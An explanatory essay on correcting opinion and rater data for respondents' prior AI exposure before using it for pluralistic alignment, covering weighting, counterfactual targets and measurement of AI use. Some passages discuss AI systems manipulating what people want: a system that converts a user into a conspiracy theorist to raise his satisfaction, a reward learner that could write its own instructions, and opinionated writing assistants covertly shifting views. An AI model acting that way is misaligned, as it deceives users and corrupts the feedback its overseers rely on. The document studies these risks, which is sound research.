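# Correcting opinion data for respondents' prior AI exposure before using it to align AI models

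## How opinion data become training targets, and how AI use can enter them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text. They then use human judgments to adjust the models to behave as people want, a step researchers call alignment. Most alignment methods reduce many people's judgments to one preferred response. Pluralistic alignment tries to keep the disagreement. In its distributional form, developers train a model so that its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. If 30% of a country opposes a policy, the model should oppose it in about 30% of its answers.

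Such a model can be no better than the opinion data behind it, and many of the people who supply those data now use AI. AI exposure is the amount of contact a person has had with AI output before answering. It can be direct, through the person's own use of chatbots or writing assistants, or indirect, through text, media and opinions shaped by AI, which also reach people who never use a chatbot. Exposure may have changed what people think. But people who use little AI also differ from heavy users in other ways, so a developer cannot discard heavy users' answers and treat the rest as what everyone would think without AI.

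### Survey shares and raters' choices

Pluralism can mean several things, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate the distributional aim from two neighbours. A model can lay out the range of views people hold on a question, or it can follow a perspective that someone specifies. Neither requires getting the proportions right. Distributional alignment does:

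P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

Here x is a question, y is a possible answer, and g is the reference population or group. The left side is the share of the model's answers that are y, and the right side is the share of people in g who answer y. The human shares are the target distribution. Their exact values are unknown, so researchers estimate them from the people who answered the survey.

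A question from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a long-running US survey, gives an idea of what a target looks like. Pew asked what priority respondents would give to more federal spending on education if they were deciding how to improve life for future generations. "A top priority" drew 53.8% of answers, "an important, but not a top priority" 34.0%, "a lower priority" 8.2% and "should not be done" 3.9%. A model that always picks the most popular answer would choose "a top priority" every time. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to spread its answers as the public does, using an error measure that is lowest when the model's shares equal the survey's. The data were 1,506 Pew questions, of which Jo held back 15% for the final test. The average distance between the model's shares and Pew's was 0.22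 before training and 0.13 afterwards on the held-back questions. (The distance counts how much probability is in the wrong place and how far along the answer scale it would have to move.)

This procedure uses the survey shares as ground truth. If AI users were over-represented among Pew's respondents, or if chatbots had changed some respondents' minds, training would still push the model towards those shares.

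The other common source of training targets is raters' comparisons. A rater reads two or more AI responses to the same prompt and scores them or picks the best. PRISM, a public dataset of this kind from 2023, holds 68,371 ratings from a panel of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Comparisons can also be turned into a target distribution. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. A single reward model, which is a model that scores responses for use in training, ranks A above B and does not represent the other 30%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes instead fitting a small set of reward models so that about 70% of them favour A.

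Prior AI exposure is harder to correct for in raters than in survey respondents, because nobody can rate AI responses without reading some. The usual demographic safeguards don't account for AI use either, since a sample can match the census on age, gender and ethnicity and still contain far too many chatbot users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, another dataset made for pluralistic alignment, with subsets balanced on those three characteristics. PRISM's US and UK samples match the census on the same three.

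### Too many AI users, or users whose views have changed

Those are two separate faults, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's shares as a sum over groups that do not overlap. With just two groups, AI users and a low-exposure group of people with little or no use of their own, the sum is:

P(y) = w_users × P_users(y) + w_low × P_low(y)

Each w is a group's share of the population, and each P is the share of that group that gives answer y. A sample with too many AI users produces wrong estimates of the w's, while AI influence on opinion changes the P's.

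In an invented country, 40% of people use AI, but 80% of the respondents to a survey do. Education spending is a top priority for 60% of users and 50% of the low-exposure group, so the raw survey result is 58%. Weighting corrects for the excess of users in the survey. A weight is the number of times a respondent's answer counts. Here each user has a weight of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%), and each low-exposure respondent has a weight of 3 (60% divided by 20%). The weighted result is 54%, which matches the figure for the whole country.

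Now suppose that AI had changed some users' answers, and that without it only 52% of them would have given that answer. The country's figure would then have been 50.8%. Reweighting to the true population shares cannot produce that number, because the 52% is a counterfactual opinion, the answer people would have given with a different AI exposure, and it appears nowhere in the data. Using the low-exposure group alone gives 50%, which is too low because the users in this example leaned slightly towards education spending before they used a chatbot. If indirect exposure has changed the low-exposure group's answers as well, even their 50% is not an AI-free figure. Getting from 54% to 50.8% requires a causal estimate of how AI use changed people's answers, which weights built to match population shares do not provide.

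Real rater pools have changed fast enough for both faults to matter in practice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Between November 2023 and September 2025, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% (roughly 100 people) to 2.1% (about 11). Recruitment cannot explain the shift, because these are the same individuals.

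It is less clear whether their opinions also changed. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is mildly reassuring, but people readily agree with their own words, and 46.8% chose to edit the text. The statements are also about AI behaviour, and familiarity with AI probably influenced them from the start, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes of the same PRISM responses. They provide little evidence about views on taxes or religion.

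AI can also enter opinion data more directly, when a respondent has a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report that such submissions are rare but that researchers routinely approve them. The respondent's own view may not have changed, but the recorded answer isn't theirs, so the remedy is to detect and remove it.

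### When models learn from the people they influence

AI influence on opinion becomes a bigger problem when training repeats. Developers train a model on people's judgments. The model then talks to many people and, some experiments suggest, changes what some of them think. Developers then train the next model on new judgments from the same public.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, attribute the danger in this loop to double counting. In their mathematical model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI merges the users' beliefs and reports the result back, and each user treats the report as independent evidence even though it already contains that user's own belief. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in oneself. If the number of users times λ₁ times λ₂ is greater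 than 1, the group never converges on the truth. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to prevent convergence. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI knows independently of its users, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could bring people back toward the truth.

For evidence from actual use, they analyzed WildChat, a log of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held over about a year on a site that passed their messages to OpenAI's GPT models. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity as the distance in the tree between two randomly drawn concepts. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They then looked at the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4,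 reasoning that the newer version had been trained on more recent human data. Their method, a regression kink design, tests whether a trend bends at a given date. Most other influences on what people type change gradually, so they should not cause a bend on that exact date.

On the main measure, the trend in the diversity of users' messages bent downwards at all three model updates, though the result for the last GPT-3.5 update depended on which measure of diversity was used. Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues compared the most active 1% of users with their own earlier messages, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the six results were statistically significant.

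There is some evidence, then, that what people typed became more uniform after updates, but the cause is unclear. A new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so people may bring it different requests without having changed their beliefs. Chat messages are also not survey answers, and WildChat has no non-users to compare with. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops in diversity occur. The loop remains a plausible mechanism supported by one suggestive set of field data.

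*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the loop to work out what it would do in the long run if it operates. In each round, a model produces several candidates, users pick their favourite, the developer retrains the model on the picks, and users' preferences drift slightly towards the new model's average output. If the picks are the only training data, an item with a large enough head start eventually crowds out everything else. If the developer mixes in a large enough share of fixed reference data each round, the system settles at the same stable point wherever it began.

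The reference data prevent the collapse, but they don't restore users' earlier preferences. In Wei and colleagues' equations, users' preferences at the stable point equal the average character of the model's output, whatever the users wanted at the start. The reference data must also come from outside the loop, and Wei and colleagues assume that such a source exists.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that clean data collection cannot restore the independence of people whom AI has already influenced. They contrast this problem with model collapse, the decline in quality that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on machine-written text. To counter model collapse, a developer can keep data from before the AI era, filter out synthetic text or pay people to write something new. These measures keep machine text out of the training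 data, but they don't remove AI's influence on a person who has discussed decisions with a chatbot for two years and then answers a survey unaided. The answers would pass any filter because a human wrote them, even though a model helped form the opinions they express.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue this point without measuring it, and they concede that the evidence of people handing their judgment over to AI is still uneven. If AI has moved opinions only slightly, then little independence has been lost. Old archives are also more useful than the argument implies. Answers that Pew collected before chatbots existed remain free of chatbot influence, although they can't show what the public thinks about anything that has come up since. The argument seems right for present-day opinion, because no survey can measure what an AI user would think today without AI. Anyone who wants that figure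 has to estimate it.

### Which parts have been tried

Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for alignment data. Even the simpler step of reweighting alignment data by AI exposure seems to be missing from the preprints where this field usually reports its work. Several of the pieces exist separately.

Raters can be weighted before training so that their mix matches the population's. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated two kinds of people who label tweets as offensive or not. The two kinds were equally common in the population, but one outnumbered the other two to one among the raters. Duplicating the scarcer kind's labels until the shares matched brought the trained model's probabilities about as close to the population's as a representative pool would have. Duplication did not help with hate speech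 labels across the full set of tweets, probably because such labels were rare. The simulated difference between raters was unrelated to AI, but the method works with any characteristic whose population share is known, so it could be applied to AI use.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a US survey weighted using population rates of AI adoption by age and education. The lighter version of the weights reduced precision only slightly, leaving the equivalent of about 1,800 equally weighted respondents. However, the survey was market research, and its target population was AI users. It screened out anyone who had not used an AI assistant in the past month, so it has no low-exposure group whose weight could be increased.

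*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to an exposure analysis of real rating data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared PRISM raters by their familiarity with language models and how often they used them, to see whether experience affects how well people's ratings match their stated priorities. They found no detectable difference. Their question is narrower than whether AI use changes opinions. Only 10% of the 1,396 raters, about 140 people, described themselves as unfamiliar with language models, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

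## Choosing which distribution of opinion to recover

Researchers who want to estimate what public opinion would be without AI must first decide what "without AI" means. It could mean that people don't use chatbots themselves but still read today's news and talk to the same friends, some of whom do use them. It could also mean that AI never influenced anyone. These two definitions give different estimates, and both can differ from what a perfect survey would find today. Choosing which of the three a model should match is partly a decision about which influences on public opinion a developer should accept, so statistics alone can't settle it.

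### Three targets in one example

In an invented population, everyone either agrees or disagrees with a statement. Half the population is low-exposure and, to keep the arithmetic simple, doesn't use AI at all. The other half uses AI. Without AI, 40% of the low-exposure half and 56% of the users would agree with the statement. Indirect influence raises agreement by 4 percentage points in both halves, and direct use raises it by another 10 points among the users.

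Let Y_i(d, m) be the answer person i would give, with 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, if their own AI use were d and the media and conversation around them were m. Let D_i be person i's actual amount of AI use. Each target is an average of these answers over the whole population.

| Target | Answer to average | Low-exposure half | AI users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's opinion | Y_i(D_i, today's surroundings) | 44% | 70% | 57% |
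| No-direct-use opinion | Y_i(0, today's surroundings) | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| No-AI opinion | Y_i(0, surroundings without AI) | 40% | 56% | 48% |

(For a question with several possible answers, the same average for each answer gives the full distribution.)

A good survey can measure the 44% and 70% in the top row. The low-exposure half have a D_i of 0, so their survey answers already reflect their no-direct-use opinion, and only the users' 60% is counterfactual. No respondent's answer is available for no-AI opinion, so a researcher has to estimate both the 40% and the 56%.

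Discarding the users' answers gives 44%, which matches none of the targets and is lower than the figure for a world without AI. The two halves are 26 points apart today, but 16 of those points are unrelated to AI. Indirect influence doesn't affect the gap, because in this example it moved both halves equally.

Both counterfactual targets need a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a claim of AI influence always invites the question "relative to what?" Their answer is to compare how a person's preferences evolve with the system and how they would evolve if the system did nothing:

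P(preferences over time | system acts) ≠ P(preferences over time | system does nothing)

If the two distributions differ, the system has influenced the person. Carroll and colleagues concede that "does nothing" is hard to define in practice. It is fairly clear for one person and one chatbot, and that is roughly the case with no-direct-use opinion, which is what a person would think if they had not used AI but everything around them were unchanged. No-AI opinion is much vaguer, because somebody has to decide whether the AI-free world still has machine translation or YouTube's recommendations, which are also AI. For some questions, no-AI opinion makes no sense as a target. In a world without AI, the public would have no view on how strictly to regulate chatbots, or at least none that a developer could use.

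### The case for opinion as it is

People can explain, defend and revise the opinions they hold today, but not the answers they would have given if they had not been exposed to AI. If a town council wants a model to predict how residents will respond to a proposal, the right figure is the uncorrected 57%. A model trained to match the corrected 48% would mislead the council about its residents.

An opinion isn't disqualified just because it came partly from outside. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) makes this point about consent, observing that nearly all our preferences have outside influences, so any fault must lie in how a particular influence works. Pettigrew compares two people under unjust social pressure. One agrees to risky surgery because everything they have ever read or heard taught them that only a productive life has value. The other, Holt, never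 wanted children, gives in to pressure to have one, comes to value parenthood by raising the child, and then consents to a second. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to the second child is fully effective and the surgery patient's consent is not, because Holt had room to make up their own mind and the patient had no access to other ways of thinking. By analogy, if someone asked a chatbot for the arguments on both sides and then changed their mind, their new opinion is perfectly good.

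Technology has also influenced people for centuries. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list writing, print, the calculator and the search engine among the tools that changed how people think, and pollsters do not correct for the effect of print. Removing AI's influence would not reveal an opinion free of influence either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which the wording and order of questions changed the preferences people expressed. It argues that people partly construct their preferences while answering and that, because influence from AI is unavoidable, the useful question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

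One answer is to let people judge their own opinions. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences people form by adapting to their circumstances are fully rational, and that a person's own appraisal of their preferences distinguishes the good ones from the bad. Applying this to AI exposure would mean leaving an opinion uncorrected if its holder stands by it on reflection.

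The influence may also have changed the person judging it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. After three rounds he is 100 ahead, so a system that maximizes his satisfaction moment by moment will convert him. The converted Bob approves. He would also pass Kanwal and Tran's version of the test, reflective endorsement, because it measures a person's regret by the preferences they end up with. (They pair it with other limits, including one on manipulation.) Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Knowing who changed and whether they are now content is therefore not enough to tell education from manipulation.

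### When a developer's own product has moved the answers

The case for correction is strongest when the developer that trains on an opinion also helped to produce it. Elster (2016) describes the underlying problem in *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983. He asks why people's wants should settle what society does if the process that shaped those wants has already pre-empted the choice. In the fable he uses as an example, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only the fox's wants count, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he couldn't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

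Something similar happens when a company retrains its model on the opinions of people its product has influenced. If all the users in the invented population use that company's chatbot, the chatbot added 5 of the 57 points in today's opinion.

A sharper form of this problem arises in systems that pursue a goal while still learning what it is. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) explain it with an envelope that contains the system's instructions. If the system must follow what the envelope contained an hour ago, it can't affect its own goal. If it must follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. If it must follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the system on, it again can't affect its goal, because anything it writes is irrelevant. The old envelope corresponds to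 surveys from before chatbots, the future envelope to today's opinion, and the hypothetical one to no-AI opinion.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world, where a simulated child has to learn from a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking either parent, stayed undecided and took the banker's reward, which scored −0.1 by the correct standard. A learner that aimed at what the mother would say if asked went straight for the doctor's reward and scored 0.9. But that learner knew for certain what she would say, whereas survey researchers have no such knowledge of what AI users would think if they had not used AI.

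A model that copies survey shares also has less reason to misbehave than the child, since it isn't rewarded for making opinions easier to match. The analogy is closer for a company that retrains repeatedly and profits when the public likes its product. Circular evidence is a problem even when it is unintentional.

One proposal is that, on these grounds, a developer should discount only covert influence. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines an influence as covert when it could not explain a person's preference unless it were hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believe they want it for its own appeal. Once they learn about the advertisements, they either find their own reasons for the desire or disown it, so the advertisements alone no longer explain it. Colburn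 argues that people under covert influence are not deciding for themselves what is valuable.

The influence in many chatbot conversations is not covert in this sense. A user who explains a change of opinion by saying "it showed me figures I hadn't seen" has given the true reason, and stating it doesn't undermine the new opinion. Covert influence is more likely from a writing assistant that slips opinions into its suggestions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. That influence was covert if it would not have worked on writers who knew about it in advance.

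Bruckner (2011) objects in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's argument fails to establish anything wrong with preferences that people form this way. This dispute matters less for training data, because a developer only has to show that a user's opinion is poor evidence for a particular purpose, not that the opinion is defective. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) draws this distinction with survey figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. Some of the widows may have had sensible reasons to be content, such as caring more about feeding their children, but their contentment would still be a bad reason to send doctors to the widowers instead.

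The 57% is likewise good evidence of how the public would vote, but weaker evidence of what values the company should build into the chatbot that helped produce that figure. This argument applies only to influence from the developer's own products, or from an industry whose models learn from one another's output, and it is strongest where the influence was covert. Recovering no-AI opinion would also remove AI's other effects on opinion, including those of what people learned from it.

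### What a correction would take away

Some of what people learned from AI is worth keeping. Tomašev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. On a question about one of those theories, a developer that tried to recover the opinions people would have held without AI would put false beliefs back into the target.

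The loss could also fall unevenly. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI advice supplements professional advice for some people and replaces it for others who could never afford it. If poorer respondents learned about tenancy law or a medical treatment from AI, removing its influence removes more knowledge from their recorded opinions than from those of people with a lawyer or a good doctor.

A developer could try to remove only the bad influence. Suppose that, of the 10 points direct use adds among users in the invented population, 6 come from learning relevant facts and 4 from one-sided framing. Keeping the 6 puts users at 66% and the whole population at 55%, between today's opinion and no-direct-use opinion. This is probably closer to what most advocates of correction want, and it resembles the estimates of informed opinion that survey researchers sometimes make. But someone has to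 decide what counts as one-sided, and the developer has to split AI's effect by mechanism, which is considerably harder than measuring the total.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar impasse in theoretical work. They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve, and found that every rule either permits undesirable influence or is so restrictive that the system should do nothing in many settings. The rule closest to the two counterfactual targets uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, but following it means losing any improvement the system could bring.

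There is a further risk of holding people to out-of-date values. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, each user has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the user's values and draws the user back towards it. Experience meanwhile draws the user towards whatever values suit current conditions. If conditions drift at a steady speed v, the user trails behind them by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

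where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly its estimate catches up with the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the default settings of their simulations (0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w), the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. As λ approaches zero, so that the assistant barely updates its picture of the user, the lag grows without limit.

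The model assumes that there is a best set of values for each moment, and it concerns personal assistants, not models trained on surveys. It illustrates how such a lag could arise but does not measure one. It is still a reason not to train on an archive of pre-chatbot surveys and never update. No-AI opinion differs in principle because it is what people would think now, after the same elections and recessions, and it would keep changing with events. In practice, it is so hard to estimate that a developer who wants it will be tempted to use the archive instead.

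Today's opinion therefore seems the right default for a model meant to represent a public. No-direct-use opinion is a reasonable second target when there is evidence that AI use has shifted answers on a question without informing anyone. It has a clearer meaning than no-AI opinion, and in the example half of the data for it already exist. Where AI has hardly changed opinion, all the targets are nearly the same, so the choice makes little difference.

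### Whether extra weight for non-users breaks equal voice

Correcting for AI exposure often means giving low-exposure respondents large weights. Whether this amounts to giving some citizens more votes than others depends on what the weights are for.

Suppose a survey of the invented population draws 80% of its respondents from the half that uses AI. Weighting the two halves equally lowers the raw result from 64.8% to 57%, which is the population's current opinion. Each low-exposure respondent then counts four times as much as a user because each represents four times as many people. The raw result violated equal voice by giving half the population 80% of the influence, so the equal-voice objection fails against weights that only restore population shares.

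The objection has force when low-exposure people stand in for everyone. The crude version drops AI users and reports 44%, leaving out half the population's opinions. A more careful version weights low-exposure respondents to match the whole population in age, education and other characteristics. If those characteristics fully explained the 16-point difference that isn't due to direct use, the result would be 52%, the same as the no-direct-use opinion. But every answer would still come from someone who doesn't use AI, and users would be represented only by non-users who resemble them.

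Philosophers have had this argument about other groups, including disabled people. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* discusses Elizabeth Barnes's objection to Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, which lists capabilities that everyone needs to flourish. Many disabled people flourish without some of them. Barnes argues that if the theory treats their satisfaction as an unreliable adaptation, it excludes them from the discussion that is supposed to produce the list. The paper itself argues that one can set a preference aside for a specific purpose without calling its holder irrational, and that disabled people's preferences should not ordinarily be set aside. A developer who assumes that all AI users have been duped makes the same kind of mistake, although AI users are not an oppressed minority.

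A causal estimate can avoid excluding users. If an experiment showed that direct use adds 10 points, a researcher could subtract 10 from the users' own 70% and average the result with the low-exposure half's 44%, so that everyone counts once. The remaining objection concerns the developer's authority to replace what users said with an estimate of what they would have said. Publishing today's opinion next to the corrected figure would at least let users see the replacement.

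The developer should also choose its correction rule before seeing which way the corrections go, and should base the rule on how AI influenced people, not on which opinions they ended up with. Nussbaum's theory could be called circular, because people with reliable preferences draw up the list, and a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list. The same objection would apply to a developer that corrected for AI's influence only where AI had moved the public away from the developer's own views.

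## Measuring a respondent's AI exposure

Real respondents have to report their own AI use, usually by answering one question about chatbots, whereas the invented population was cleanly divided into people who use AI and people who don't. The answer to that one question combines how often someone uses AI, how long they have used it, what they use it for, which system they use, and how much AI output they see without choosing to.

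Suppose one respondent is a programmer who sends a chatbot forty coding questions a day, and another is a retired teacher who asks one every Sunday whether she should forgive her brother. By frequency of use, the programmer is far more exposed. But in a survey about family obligations, the teacher's exposure is the greater concern because her conversations are about the survey's topic.

For a question about values, what respondents use AI for probably matters most, and counting only certain uses greatly changes how many people qualify as exposed. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots. Of all adults, 42% use them to search for information, but only 13% to get news, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The published list of purposes doesn't include asking moral or political questions,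 which some respondents may have counted as searching for information. Work use is also relevant, since in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues an opinionated writing assistant shifted people's views while they were simply writing.

How long a respondent has used AI matters because small influences could add up. Researchers can also use the start date to identify which of a panel member's earlier answers were given before they used a chatbot. Which system the respondent used matters because models can express different views, and because the case for correction is strongest when the developer's own product has changed the respondent's answers.

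Exposure to AI that people didn't choose to use is the easiest kind to overlook. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% don't and 10% aren't sure. Even if every chatbot user reads them, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of non-users. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found a similar pattern in one month of browsing records from 900 adults. In that month, 58% made a search that produced an AI summary and 13% visited the website of an AI tool. Reading such a summary is indirect exposure, so an estimate of no-direct-use opinion leaves its influence in place, while an estimate of no-AI opinion has to remove it. A survey should therefore record summary reading separately from chatbot use.

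Asking about "AI" in general doesn't solve the problem. Pew also asks how often people interact with artificial intelligence, and 51% said about once a day or more, compared with 24% for chatbots. In mid-December 2022, when ChatGPT was about two weeks old, 41% already said they interacted with AI that often. Most of them must have been thinking of something other than ChatGPT, perhaps voice assistants or recommendations.

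### Conflicting population shares

To correct a sample with too many AI users, a researcher needs to know what share of the population uses AI. Besides Pew's figures, the polling firm SSRS (2026) and Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) provide estimates. Eurostat's draws on the EU's official household survey.

| Source and date | What counts as use | Period | Share |
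|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Has ever used an AI chatbot | Lifetime | 33% of US adults |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever uses an AI chatbot | Current habit | 49% of US adults |
| SSRS, February 2026 | Used at least one major AI platform | Past week | 52% of US adults |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Used generative AI tools | Past three months | 33% of people aged 16–74 in the EU |

The two Pew rows can't be read as a simple trend because Pew changed the wording between them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to "have you ever used" and probably no to "do you ever use", so the change may hide some of the growth. In 2024 Pew also asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted the other 28% as non-users.

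Raters for PRISM, the 2023 rating dataset, reported how familiar they were with language models and how often they used them. Familiarity is a poor measure of use. About 10% of raters in one analysis called themselves unfamiliar with language models, while 19.4% of those who returned two years later had never used one in 2023. These figures come from different subsets of PRISM, but they suggest that many people had heard about chatbots without trying one.

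The two American figures for February 2026 conflict. The share of people who used a chatbot in the past week is 52%, but the share who ever use one, from Pew, is 49%. The weekly share should be smaller, since weekly users are only some of all users. Sampling error could explain the gap between the two figures, but Pew's own weekly figure must be below 49%. In its survey, 34% of adults use chatbots several times a week or more, and 15% use them less often, some of them perhaps once a week.

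A breakdown by platform suggests that the difference arises with Gemini. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, 36% of the adults in SSRS's February survey had used ChatGPT in the past week, below the 44% in Pew's survey who ever use it. For Gemini, SSRS's weekly share was 25%, slightly above Pew's "ever" share of 24%. PPC Land points out that someone who reaches Gemini once from a Google search may report weekly use. The same person may not think of themselves as a chatbot user when Pew asks.

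Conflicting benchmarks can change the estimate of today's opinion by several points. In the invented population, 44% of the low-exposure half and 70% of AI users agree with the statement, so today's opinion is 44% plus 26 points times the share of users. User shares of 49% and 52% give nearly the same result, 56.7% and 57.5%, but a share of 34% gives 52.8%. In practice, a stricter definition of a user would also change the opinions in each group. The more serious risk is a mismatch, in which a researcher asks respondents whether they ever use chatbots and then weights them to the share who use them several times a week. The safest way to avoid this is to copy the benchmark's question word for word, including any list of brand names. If two good benchmarks still disagree, the researcher can run the correction with each and publish both results.

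Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. SSRS's weekly share had reached 65% by mid-May 2026, though part of that rise may come from SSRS adding Meta AI to the list in its questionnaire in March. In the invented population, 13 extra points of AI use would move the weighted result by 3.4 points. Shares also vary by country, from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark in Eurostat's data, so the EU average is the wrong benchmark for a survey of either country.

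### What people report and what logs record

Even a well-worded question depends on respondents' memory and honesty. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) compares self-reports with activity logs for 731 Microsoft product managers who agreed to share them. The rank correlation between how often they said they used generative AI and how many queries they had sent to Microsoft's Copilot was 0.37, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. This figure may understate how accurate their answers were, because the logs covered only Copilot, so a person who preferred ChatGPT would have seemed to exaggerate. Most of those who didn't manage staff also chose the same answer, "daily or almost daily", which left little variation to rank.

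Emily McKinley and colleagues found a similar result in the general public (Dolan, 2025, *Most people rarely use AI*). They collected up to 90 days of Chrome browsing history from 455 people. Participants' estimates of their own AI use correlated only moderately with their visits to AI websites. But the histories left out phone apps and other browsers, so some of the disagreement may be due to this missing data.

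Logs can also attribute use to the wrong person. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, 77.4% reported consulting a chatbot about teaching, more than its logs showed. But 40% of respondents to a later question had lent their phones to other teachers so that they could use the chatbot. Teachers who borrowed a phone had no log of their own, and their use was recorded as the owner's. Donated chat histories also miss people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected them in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that its data excludes anyone who reaches AI mainly through WhatsApp, search engines or Gemini.

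People seem to report more accurately on a specific, recent task. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial that allowed some students to use AI for a learning task. Allowing it raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to account activity and by 60.9 points according to the students. The students were less reliable about what they had used it for, reporting drafting and editing less often than the logs showed. Surveys can also capture broad patterns of use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) finds that students' reports at one elite college broadly match Claude and ChatGPT logs from other students. But a survey can describe a group correctly and still misclassify many individuals, and correcting opinion data requires classifying each respondent correctly.

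Embarrassment can bias self-reports of AI use downward. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The students are one another's peers, so accurate answers would have matched. In a second survey, described in the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, undergraduates attributed the gap mostly to shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. The public broadcaster KQED notes that students may also overestimate how much others use AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the podcast's host suggests that employees may instead exaggerate their use when their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agrees that context matters.

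### What happens when 15% are in the wrong group

If the errors are unrelated to opinion, they make AI users and low-exposure people look more alike than they are. The invented population has a true gap of 26 points between its two equal halves. Suppose a survey puts 15% of each half in the wrong group:

recorded users: 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 44% = 66.1%

recorded low-exposure: 0.85 × 44% + 0.15 × 70% = 47.9%

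The gap shrinks to 18.2 points. When the groups are the same size and have the same error rate e, the general rule is:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

A researcher who knows e can divide the measured gap by 1 − 2e to recover the 26 points. At an error rate of 50%, the question is no better than a coin toss and the measured gap is zero.

Misclassification does more damage when the sample is unbalanced. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents use AI and 20 don't. With the same 15% error rate, the low-exposure group contains 12 users alongside 17 non-users, so about two-fifths of it are AI users. Weighting the two recorded groups equally lowers the raw result from 64.8% to about 61.8%, still well above the correct 57%.

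The formula also assumes that errors in reporting AI use are unrelated to people's opinions. If the students who hide their AI use are mainly those who think it is cheating, and they also hold stricter views on other matters, the observed gap could shrink by more than the formula predicts, or it could grow.

### AI used while answering

Someone who rarely uses AI may still ask a chatbot how to answer a survey question, so surveys need to measure this kind of help separately from prior AI exposure.

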